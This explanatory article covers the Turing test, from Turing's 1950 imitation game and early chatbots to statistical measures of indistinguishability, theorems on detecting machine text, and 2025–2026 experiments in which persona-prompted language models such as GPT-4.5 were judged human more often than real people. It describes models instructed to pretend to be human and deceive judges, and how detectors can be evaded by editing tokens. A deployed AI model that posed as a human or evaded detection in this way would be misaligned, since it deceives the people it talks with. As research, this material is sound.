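# Artificial General Intelligence and the Point at Which People Can No Longer Tell Machine from Human

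## Turing's imitation game and today's language models

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their output alone, usually typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first version in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. For decades afterwards, programs did well only when the rules or the judges were lenient. But some large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass in short chats when instructed to play a human character. Informed people still disagree about how long it will be before even a determined judge who knows these systems well cannot tell them from people, and about how that would relate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can.

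### The game of 1950

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it almost at once. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", one would have to settle it with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with what he called the imitation game.

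The imitation game has three players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but this doesn't help much, because if she writes that she is the woman and that the judge shouldn't listen to the other player, the man can write the same. If the judge asks about hair, the man can reply that his longest strands are about nine inches. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge can't identify the players by their voices.

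Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He offered this question as a replacement for his opening one.

Besides hiding voices, the typed channel is meant to separate a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. The judge may ask about nearly anything, and in Turing's sample questions he requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The imaginary witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, and takes thirty seconds over the sum. Its answer is wrong by a hundred, an error Turing did not comment on.

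Turing called the players whom the judge questions "witnesses", and the term is still used. In a three-party test, the judge questions one human and one machine side by side and picks the human. Turing also described a two-party test, in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, where each member of a jury questions a single hidden witness and says whether it is human. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he recognized that jurors who dreaded the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person might answer "machine" every time without thinking about it. The three-party test prevents this because the judge has to call one of the two witnesses human.

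### The criterion and the prediction

Turing's criterion compares two error rates. He gave no figure for the first, but suppose judges go wrong in 30 out of 100 games between a man and a woman. A machine does as well as the man if judges also go wrong in about 30 out of 100 games when it takes his place. If men are better at the deception, the machine has to be better too. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed the man–woman game as a red herring. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, replies that the game is part of the scoring, because without it there is no baseline to compare the machine with.

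The famous 70% figure comes from a forecast Turing made elsewhere in the paper. He wrote that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected this to take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000 digits, roughly one six-thousandth as many.

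Many later writers conflated Turing's forecast with his test. Some accounts, the encyclopedia notes, treat the forecast as the pass mark, so that a machine passes once it fools 30% of judges. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the judge, and others keep the comparison with the man–woman game. The choice matters because a machine that just meets the forecast still loses seven games in ten, and it would be odd to call it indistinguishable from a person. Recent experiments mostly report a win rate, the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Guessing alone would produce a win rate of 50%.

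Turing made a second forecast, which people quote much less. In the 1952 broadcast, his colleague Max Newman raised the case of a test with "no questions barred", and Turing said that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance in it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot draws attention to this remark in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. So Turing expected modest success in a short chat by about 2000, a date programs missed, and success against unrestricted questioning in 2052 or later.

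Turing specified five minutes only in his forecast. He set no duration or number of rounds for the game itself, so a judge could in principle go on until confident. He wrote only that the judges should be "average", adding in 1952 that they should not be experts on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) explains this choice by Turing's dispute at the time with critics who were sure that humans stood above everything else in nature, and whom he could tease with a machine that an ordinary person could not pick out. But "average" doesn't fix a level of skill, since many average judges now exchange typed messages with machines daily, which the average judge of 1950 had never done.

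In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) finds four pairings of the players A and B in Turing's 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. In the last, a man takes B's part, and Turing did not say whether the players' aims had changed. If they hadn't, the man and the machine are both pretending to be women. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test*, a survey of the test's first fifty years, find some sense in this. Neither a man nor a machine is a woman, so the contest compares two impostors on equal terms. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing meant the machine to pass as a woman, and the later evidence favors him. In a 1951 broadcast Turing spoke simply of imitating a brain, and in 1952 he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man.

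Nearly everyone since Turing has dropped the gender question and paired a machine posing as a human with a human who isn't posing as anything. This is probably harder for the machine. If the human impostor in Turing's version fooled the judge in 30% of games, the machine would only have to match that 30%, but in the newer version it has to reach 50% to be indistinguishable from a real person.

Gonçalves argues that Turing never meant anyone to run the game. On this view, Turing varied the players as a physicist varies the conditions of a thought experiment, to make readers doubt that "machine" and "thinking" exclude each other. Turing's text gives this some support. He imagined a reader asking why he did not try the experiment straight away, and answered that his question was about imaginable computers, not those available at the time. Whether or not Gonçalves is right about Turing's intention,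 the 1950 paper does not give a full protocol, so anyone who runs a Turing test has to choose the duration, judges and pass mark, and defend those choices.

### Programs before language models

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1964 and 1965, was the first program to make the problem vivid. It played a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's remarks. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) describes how ELIZA looked for key words in what the user typed, fitted the sentence to a ready-made pattern, swapped the pronouns and returned the result as a statement or question. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here." When no pattern fitted, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Many early users were convinced that they were talking with a person, and some asked for privacy with the program. Weizenbaum was so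 appalled that he became a leading critic of AI research.

That did not count as passing Turing's test, though, because ELIZA's users had no reason to suspect anything and were not trying to expose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that Turing's machine has to withstand questioning, over many trials, by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine.

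In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tried something closer to a real test with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with actual patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. Imitating a paranoid patient made the test easier, because psychiatrists expect evasions and non sequiturs from such patients and the program's failures therefore looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a satirical proposal for a perfect model of an autistic patient who does not respond at all, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

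The Loebner Prize, endowed by the New York manufacturer Hugh Loebner, turned the test into a public contest starting in 1991. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee at the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum. His classic criticism of it, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), reports that the prize committee knew no program had a chance at Turing's game and therefore changed the rules. Each witness had a single topic, and judges had to stay on it and talk naturally, as they would with a stranger, without "trickery or guile".

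Each of ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of eight witnesses, of which six were programs and two were people. Equipment trouble had eliminated two other human witnesses and halved the time. The judges mistook a program for a human in eight of sixty cases. Five of those mistakes involved one program, by Joseph Weintraub, whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber admired the trick. A program whose topic is whimsy can change the subject, ignore the question or talk nonsense without seeming out of character. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human witness whose topic was Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about the subject.

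Shieber's main complaint was that the rules banned questions that would have exposed the programs. After the contest he asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. Both broke the rule against trickery. Shieber also objected to the limit on topics, because a narrow subject doesn't make conversation a narrower task. The referees had to decide whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was a question about Washington. Finally, he argued that a yearly prize for a goal so far beyond current technology rewards the wrong work. He compared it to a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo's day, which would have gone first to someone with big springs on his shoes and then each year to someone with bigger springs.

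Christian reports that the contest required fixed topics only in its first few years, after which the conversation could range from small talk to philosophy. In 2008 the best program came within one vote of fooling 30% of the judges. That result is less surprising given the transcripts, in which the human witnesses were so dull that judges apologized to them for the small talk. A program has few chances to fail in a five-minute chat about the weather, even if the rules allow the judge to ask much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes from about a decade of earlier transcripts that fairly unsubtle questions would have exposed every program.

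The best-known claim from this period that a machine passed the Turing test concerns Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. At a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London, it convinced about a third of its judges in five-minute chats that it was human. The organizers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. An account on BBVA OpenMind still describes the event in those words, but Proudfoot denies that the program passed.

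People usually object to Goostman's character, because a boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for clumsy English and gaps in his knowledge. PARRY used the same trick. But Turing told his radio audience that the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, and Proudfoot accepts that these include posing as a foreigner. The pass mark is a more serious problem. The claim that Goostman passed rests on Turing's forecast, not his criterion. A program that fools a third of its judges has still failed to fool most of them. At most, Goostman met in 2014 a forecast that Turing had made for about 2000.

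### Language models, prompts and personas

All these programs relied on replies or patterns that a programmer had written in advance. A large language model instead learns the statistical patterns of human language and uses them, as PsyPost puts it, "to predict the next word in a sequence". Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and feed it an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. To produce text, the finished model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers.

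A prompt is the text that the model starts from, such as a question, a page of instructions, or the whole conversation so far. The training text includes writing by lawyers, teenagers, novelists and people quarreling on forums, so the model has learned the patterns of many kinds of writer. The prompt largely determines which of them the output will resemble, without changing the billions of numbers in the model.

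By default, a commercial chatbot doesn't write like a stranger in a chat window, and nearly all the qualities that make it a good assistant help a judge identify it in a Turing test. It acquires these qualities in a second round of training, when developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Raters tend to prefer answers that are complete, polite, correctly spelled and honest, and a chatbot asked about its weekend will often reply that it is an AI and doesn't have weekends. A stranger in a five-minute chat might type half a line in lower case and neither know nor care what the capital of Mongolia is.

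A persona prompt counteracts this by telling the model which human character to play and how that character writes. Jones and Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that GPT-4.5 passed a three-party test when given such a prompt, and that the models did far worse without one. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release on the same research, Benjamin Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

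A persona prompt looks much more like the tricks Turing permitted in the game than the preparation he condemned. Gonçalves thinks Turing would have disqualified any machine specially prepared for the test, and cites a lecture of about 1951 in which Turing called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a learning machine's experiences so that it grows into a form chosen beforehand. But that remark concerns how a machine gets its abilities, while Turing's permission to use tricks, a year or so later, concerns how it plays the game. A persona prompt doesn't teach the model to hold a conversation, though it does mean that a person has supplied part of the performance by judging what a convincing stranger sounds like.

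The Stanford Encyclopedia begins by separating two questions that recur in writing about such tests. The empirical question is whether people can tell the machine from the human, under stated conditions and at a stated rate, and experiments can answer it. The conceptual question is what follows about thought or intelligence if people can't tell. No win rate settles this second question, because intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A highly intelligent machine that refused on principle to lie would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. ELIZA convinced many of its users, though it did little more than match key words and swap pronouns.

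## What it means for a machine to be indistinguishable from a person

Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person depends on who is judging, which people the machine is compared with, the channel and length of the conversation, and whether the judge knows that a machine may be present. The same machine can pass under one set of conditions and fail under another.

### The terms of the relation

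Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues point out in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) that a machine can be indistinguishable from its target only relative to a particular judge. They had language models imitate and judge one another, and found that extra turns of questioning helped strong judges a good deal but did not help a weak one. An imitation that a small model cannot detect can therefore be obvious to a large one.

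Turing asked for an "average" judge. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, reads this as a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many judges' verdicts. But the same mean can result from guessing or from consistent disagreement. If five of ten judges always identify the machine and the other five always take it for the human, the jury is right half the time, just as it would be on average if every judge guessed.

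The choice of judge also matters. A machine posing as a particular accountant may convince strangers for an hour but fail when the accountant's colleague asks about a lunch they had together. Even a little shared background may help a judge. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their GPT-4.5 study, Jones and Bergen (2026) suggest that students were better judges than online workers partly because they could ask fellow students about campus slang and lunch spots.

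Humans do not all write in one way either. Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that no single statistical distribution covers a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language. He recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so machine help made them look more human. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Another team built detectors specifically for essays from one graduate admissions test. These separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers.

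Even a machine whose wording is flawless can give itself away by answering a long question in half a second, so Jones and Bergen delayed each machine reply according to the length of the messages. They also capped messages at 300 characters, so the machine never had to write at length. The format of the test can also affect whether judges are right. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), participants facing a language model without special prompting were right in 28 of 41 cases in a simple version of the test and in 27 of 29 in an enhanced one.

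A longer conversation can expose a machine that a shorter one would not. A machine that invents a name for its sister whenever someone asks, then forgets it, passes any conversation in which the sister comes up only once. A warning that the other party may be a machine can also make detection easier. A customer might chat with a support agent for ten minutes without wondering whether it is a person. If she then learns that half the agents are machines, she may reread the same transcript and immediately recognize that hers was one. In a two-party test, a warning can also mislead, because a judge who expects mostly machines will mistake curt people for machines.

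A machine is indistinguishable from certain humans, to certain judges, over a given channel, for a given time and with a given warning, if the judges can tell them apart no better than chance plus a small amount ε. A claim of indistinguishability must specify these terms to be true or false. Mitropolsky and colleagues take ε from cryptography, where it is the advantage over guessing that one is prepared to ignore.

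### The best possible judge

One way to set aside the judge's failings is to imagine a judge who has none. Suppose this judge reads one reply to a question about a hidden witness's weekend, and the witness is equally likely to be a person or a machine. People reply with a fragment 60% of the time, a full sentence 30% and a paragraph 10%. The machine replies with a fragment 40% of the time, a full sentence 30% and a paragraph 30%.

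The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

Here x runs over all possible replies, and H(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that a human and the machine produce x. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2.

The best possible judge knows both sets of probabilities and always names the likelier source, which means "human" for a fragment, "machine" for a paragraph and either for a sentence. This judge is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2, or 60% of the time. It is wrong the other 40% of the time because both sources produce some of the same replies, and no judge can do better. At a TV of 0, the two sources are identical and the best possible judge can only guess. Certainty requires a TV of 1, which means, as Schnell points out, that the two sources can have no possible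 text in common. Ordinary sentences fail this condition because either source could produce them.

If the judge instead sees one reply from each witness and has to pick the human, as in a three-party test, the same probabilities mean the judge is right 63% of the time. Comparison helps a little because one witness's reply may be revealing when the other's is ambiguous.

In a conversation, x stands for a whole transcript, and the judge's questions influence which transcripts occur. A program that inspects a finished essay has no such influence. A person and a machine may give nearly the same answers to a question about the weekend but respond differently when asked to repeat some gibberish from ten messages ago. Schnell therefore lets the best possible judge choose the questioning strategy with the largest TV, including strategies in which each question depends on the answers so far. Because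 an adaptive judge can still use a fixed list of questions, being able to adapt never hurts the best possible judge and sometimes helps a great deal.

Nobody can run this ideal test because, as Mitropolsky and colleagues note, it would mean comparing the machine with its target in infinitely many contexts. Cryptographers face a similar problem and distinguish two notions, which *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) sets out. Two sources are statistically indistinguishable if even a judge with unlimited computing power can do almost no better than guess which is which. They are computationally indistinguishable, which is easier to achieve, if the same is true of every judge who has to finish in a reasonable time.

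A watermark shows the gap between what the best possible judge can detect and what people notice. A developer can make a model favor words from a secret, constantly changing list. Anyone with the key can recognize a long passage almost at once, while a reader without it may notice nothing. The total variation distance (TV) between the model's text and human text is therefore large. If "indistinguishable" meant that even the best possible judge couldn't tell the difference, the model would fail even if it fooled everyone alive. That standard is too strict for a claim about people, but the best possible judge's accuracy is an upper limit for every judge, human or machine.

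### How evidence builds up

TV treats a transcript as a single object, so it doesn't measure how much each further exchange helps to tell machine from person. Psychologists use a more convenient measure from signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from any bias toward one answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to human and machine text.

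Suppose each reply gives the judge an impression of how human it is, and these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for human replies and one for machine replies. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The curves coincide at d′ = 0 and still overlap by about 92% at d′ = 0.2, which corresponds to a total variation distance (TV) of 0.08.

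In a three-party test, the judge compares impressions of two witnesses and picks the one who seems more human. The difference between the impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the judge has n exchanges with each witness, and each exchange carries independent evidence, the gap between the averages grows n-fold while the random variation grows only √n-fold. The total sensitivity is therefore d′√n, and accuracy is Φ(d′√n/√2).

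The table gives the results for d′ = 0.2. In the last column, the impressions from any two exchanges with the same witness have a correlation of 0.1 instead of being independent.

| Exchanges with each witness | Two-party test, independent | Three-party test, independent | Three-party test, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| 25 | 69% | 76% | 65% |
| 100 | 84% | 92% | 67% |

If exchanges are independent, a difference that is almost invisible in one reply becomes clear after a hundred, but short tests can't detect it reliably. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, the median conversation had 22 messages, or about 11 exchanges, for which the formula gives only 68%.

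In the correlated column, however, accuracy levels off at 67%, and a thousand more exchanges would not raise it. A terse witness is terse in every reply. Once the judge has noticed this, more terse replies add little, because some people are terse too. Much of what a judge learns in a long chat is about the witness's character and doesn't help determine whether the witness is a machine.

Dependence can also work against the machine. Suppose the machine that keeps renaming its sister picks each time from 100 equally common names. Each answer on its own is exactly what a person might say, so d′ is zero for every reply. But a person gives the same name twice, while this machine does so only one time in a hundred, so a judge who asks twice is almost always right. The formula misses this evidence because it lies in the relation between replies. Whether a long conversation favors the judge therefore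 depends on whether the machine's faults are more like the terseness or the sister's name, which no formula can determine in advance.

### Theorems about detecting machine text

Most formal results on the limits of detection concern the simpler case of a detector that reads finished text and can't ask questions. Varshney and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, calculate how fast the detector's errors fall as the text gets longer. If the rate at which it mistakes human text for machine text is held fixed, the chance that it misses machine text shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one token carries about its source.

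D also equals the model's average log loss on human text, which training reduces, minus the inherent unpredictability (entropy) of that text. Better language models are therefore harder to detect, but as long as D is above zero, they can still be detected given a long enough text.

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, measure indistinguishability by the number of tokens a judge needs to tell machine from human. Their ideal judge starts at even odds, adds up the evidence from each token and stops when confident enough. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6, so if each token carries 0.001 units of evidence on average, the judge needs roughly 4,600 tokens. With half as much evidence per token, the judge needs twice as many. Because people are worse than the ideal judge, Barnett and Besiroglu divide a human judge's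 evidence by a "slowdown" factor, which they roughly guess to be between about 10 and 290. At a factor of 10, the same judgment takes about 46,000 tokens.

Both calculations assume either that tokens are independent or that language is ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough text from one source has the same statistics as the whole source. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that real language isn't like this but call the assumption a useful approximation. The approximation is poor for humans in general, because one novelist's writing won't resemble the average of all writers, even after a million words.

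In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) lists two of the argument's hidden assumptions: ergodicity, and the idea that a human judge updates in the same direction as an ideal judge, only more slowly. Later experiments count against the second assumption. A judge who was merely slow would still do slightly better than chance on average, but Jones and Bergen's judges moved in the wrong direction, picking GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt as the human over the real person in 73% of games.

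A sharper dispute began with Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*. Their theorem limits a detector's AUROC, a standard score equal to the chance that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. (This is also the accuracy of a three-party judge who reads one text from each source.) For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

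At a TV of 0.2, no detector can score above 68%, and a score of 90% requires a TV above 0.55. The theorem holds for any two sources and needs no assumptions about language. But to conclude that detection will keep getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues have to assume that more advanced models produce text closer to human text in TV. They found this in artificial three-token sequences and in estimates from GPT-2 family models, but they acknowledge that measuring the true distance from a finite sample is extremely difficult.

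Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound applies to one text at a time. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent samples, the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the sources are identical. They calculated that the number of samples needed for a given score grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%.

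They also proved a version for dependent samples, in which text falls into separate topics and passages depend on each other only within a topic. Dependence of this kind raises the number of samples needed but never makes detection impossible. It is a mild kind of dependence, though, because it excludes traits that carry across topics, such as the witness's terseness.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, since one describes what happens as the sources become more alike and the other describes how more evidence helps detect the difference that remains. He is right about the mathematics, but Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem compares the machine with a single known human source, and a judge who meets a stranger doesn't know which of many human sources to expect.

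Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, consider a whole class of human writers, any of whom may have produced the text, and let an adversary replace a share of the machine's tokens. Their theorem gives the exact boundary at which detection becomes impossible. The boundary depends on the writer the machine matches most closely, meaning the one for whom the machine's greatest overuse of any token is smallest. If the adversary can replace one token in five and the machine uses no token more than 1.25 times as often as that writer, well-chosen replacements can make its text match the writer's exactly, and no detector succeeds at any length. If the ratio is higher for some token, some detector's errors vanish as the text grows.

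When there is no editing, the theorem implies that a machine can escape detection forever if and only if it writes exactly like some admissible human. It doesn't have to reproduce the variety of human writing.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions about the text: each token may depend only on a fixed length of preceding text, every token that one source could use at a given point must be possible for the others, and a return to any earlier state must always be possible. To succeed, the detector must also know the class of human writers and the amount of editing, which Li and colleagues say is seldom possible in practice. None of the theorems covers a judge who asks questions. They do make it implausible that a machine could stay hidden at every length merely by being close to human, since closeness only delays detection and avoiding it permanently requires an exact match, with or without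 editing.

### Why a result near 50% is not enough

Experimenters don't know these distributions. They know only how many games were played and how many verdicts were correct, and the usual way to analyze such counts is badly suited to showing that two things are the same. Suppose judges identify the machine in seven games out of ten. Pure guessing would produce a result at least this far from five about a third of the time, so the result is "not significantly different from 50%", but it is also what one would expect from judges who are right 70% of the time. With few enough games, no result can differ significantly from 50%, so any machine would pass.

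In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a null result may only mean that judges guessed at random or that the experiment was too small. To address this, they include ELIZA both there and in the 2026 study. If judges reliably identify ELIZA as a machine but not the language model, they were evidently paying attention. This shows that the experiment can detect a large difference between machine and person, but it may still miss a small one.

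Very large experiments, by contrast, can make a difference statistically significant even when it is far too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than eleven thousand paired trials, so it used an equivalence test. In this kind of test, the experimenter chooses a range within which a difference would be unimportant, say 5 percentage points either side of 50%, then runs one test to rule out a true rate above that range and another to rule out a true rate below it. The data support equivalence only if both tests succeed. With this method, a small experiment makes a claim of sameness harder to support rather than easier.

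*BEAGLE* (2026) applies the method to a system that simulates records of students' work. In 852 judgments, 71 people were right 52.8% of the time, which narrowly missed being significantly different from chance (p = 0.053). They tended to answer "real", doing so for 62.6% of the real records and 56.8% of the synthetic ones. Correcting for that bias gives a d′ of 0.15. The chosen margin was a d′ of 0.3 in either direction, and the result was significantly inside both limits, with the larger of the two p-values at 0.038.

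The strength of the conclusion depends on the margin. A d′ of 0.3 is small for one record: a judge comparing a real record with a synthetic one would be right 58% of the time. But if the evidence from different records were independent, a judge comparing a set of 25 real records with a set of 25 synthetic ones would be right 86% of the time. A margin that is negligible for a brief contact can be large over a term's work, so the experimenter should choose it before seeing the data, based on the intended length of contact.

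*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data would support. The same calculation can be applied to one of Jones and Bergen's results. Their undergraduates picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona prompt, as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. This counted as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%. But the tightest margin it supports, at the usual 5% level, is about 12.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both an indistinguishable machine and judges who are right 60% of the time.

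Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 games, since the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). Jones and Bergen had about 250 games for each persona-prompted model in the five-minute tests and 150 in the longer one. Even with 385 games, a machine whose true win rate was exactly 50% would pass a 5-point equivalence test only about one time in four. An 80% chance of passing would take about 860 games, and measuring the rate to within one point would take about 9,600.

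These findings apply only to the judges who took part. Even a precise 50% would not show whether the text contained no difference or the judges, as Zhao and colleagues put it, failed to read out a difference that was there.

### A person, people in general, or one particular person

In the weakest sense of "passing", a machine passes when a judge calls it human, and this is all that a two-party test measures directly. Interpreting the result also requires knowing how often the same judges call real people human. If they call the machine human in 54% of chats and real people human in 80%, they can tell the two apart quite well but tend to answer "human".

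To be indistinguishable from humans in general, a machine must be judged human as often as people are, which in a three-party test means a win rate of exactly 50%. GPT-4.5 fails by this definition because its win rate was 73%. Someone who knew this and reversed the judges' verdicts would be right in 73% of games, so the best possible judge must do at least as well.

Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, too. If two real people competed, one of them might also win most of the time by being warmer or funnier. This fairly answers the charge that GPT-4.5 seemed inhuman, but it changes the claim. Across randomly chosen pairs of people, the win rate has to average 50%, because every win for one is a loss for the other. A machine that consistently wins 73% of its games resembles a single charming person playing in every game. GPT-4.5's persona prompt described one character,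 an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A judge who plays once may be unable to tell, but one who plays twenty times may wonder why so many strangers have the same personality. Matching one possible human isn't enough to pass for a population, although under Li and colleagues' theorem it is enough to evade a detector that reads a single text.

Passing for a particular person, to a judge who knows that person, is a different task again. Mitropolsky and colleagues show the difficulty with a short proof in which all copies of the target share a password and the judge can ask for it. An imitator that has never met the target fails, however well it reproduces the target's style. An imitator that can question the target beforehand can ask for the password and then imitate perfectly. People who work together share thousands of details that can serve as passwords,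 most of them trivial, like who spilled the coffee or what the printer's nickname is. Fluency doesn't give a machine these details, so it could become indistinguishable from people in general and still fail with the first judge who knew the person it claimed to be. A much less polished machine might last longer if it had that person's messages and diary.

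## The standard three-party test and its results

The claim that machines have passed the Turing test rests mainly on three experiments that Jones and Bergen published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. Each was a three-party test, so its main result is a win rate.

### How the games worked

For the two five-minute experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at their university, who earned course credit, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds in random order, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen, sent the first message in each, and could send one message of up to 300 characters before waiting for an answer. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, judges chose which witness they thought was human, rated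 their confidence and typed a reason. Nobody found out after a round whether the verdict was right.

After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, about four from each side.

There were six machine witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played both with and without a persona prompt. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played without one. The sixth was ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns the user's remarks into questions. It served as a check on whether judges could spot any machine at all. If they had failed to spot even ELIZA, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 would have meant little. No judge met the same persona-prompted model twice.

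Even without a persona prompt, the models were told in a basic prompt that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. The basic prompt also included the rules, recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay for the study or the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt added the introverted, slang-using young character, which Jones and Bergen chose after trying five prompts on seven models.

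*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* prints the full prompt from their earlier two-party study, which shows how specific such instructions can be. The prompt describes someone young and "kind of sassy" who types in lower case, hardly uses punctuation and never writes a full sentence when a word or two will do. This person is bad at math, knows no foreign languages, and uses little slang at first because they don't know the other player yet. The program also gave the model a name, an American city, the local time and the top of the music charts. It delayed each reply by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, with more time for reading and thinking, so a 30-character reply took at least about ten seconds.

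### Win rates in the five-minute games

The last column of the table gives a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of games. This is the range of true win rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | All games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 72.8% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56.3% | 50–62% |
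| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38.2% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 35.5% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23.3% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21.6% | 15–30% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three games out of four, and even the low end of its interval is far above the 50% expected from guessing. LLaMa's 56% is less clear because it averages a comfortable win among Prolific participants and a narrow loss among students.

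The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by about 37 percentage points, with an interval of 28 to 47, and LLaMa's by about 18, with an interval of 8 to 29. Judges were randomly assigned to a version, so the prompt must have caused most of this difference. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was still told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but in neither group did it do significantly better than ELIZA, a program that matches key words. It had a modest lead when the groups were pooled.

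Every machine did worse against students than against Prolific participants. Students asked more logic and math questions, while Prolific participants asked more about emotions and tried more often to get the witness to say something taboo. But students were also more accurate with all but one of the strategies that both groups used, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference.

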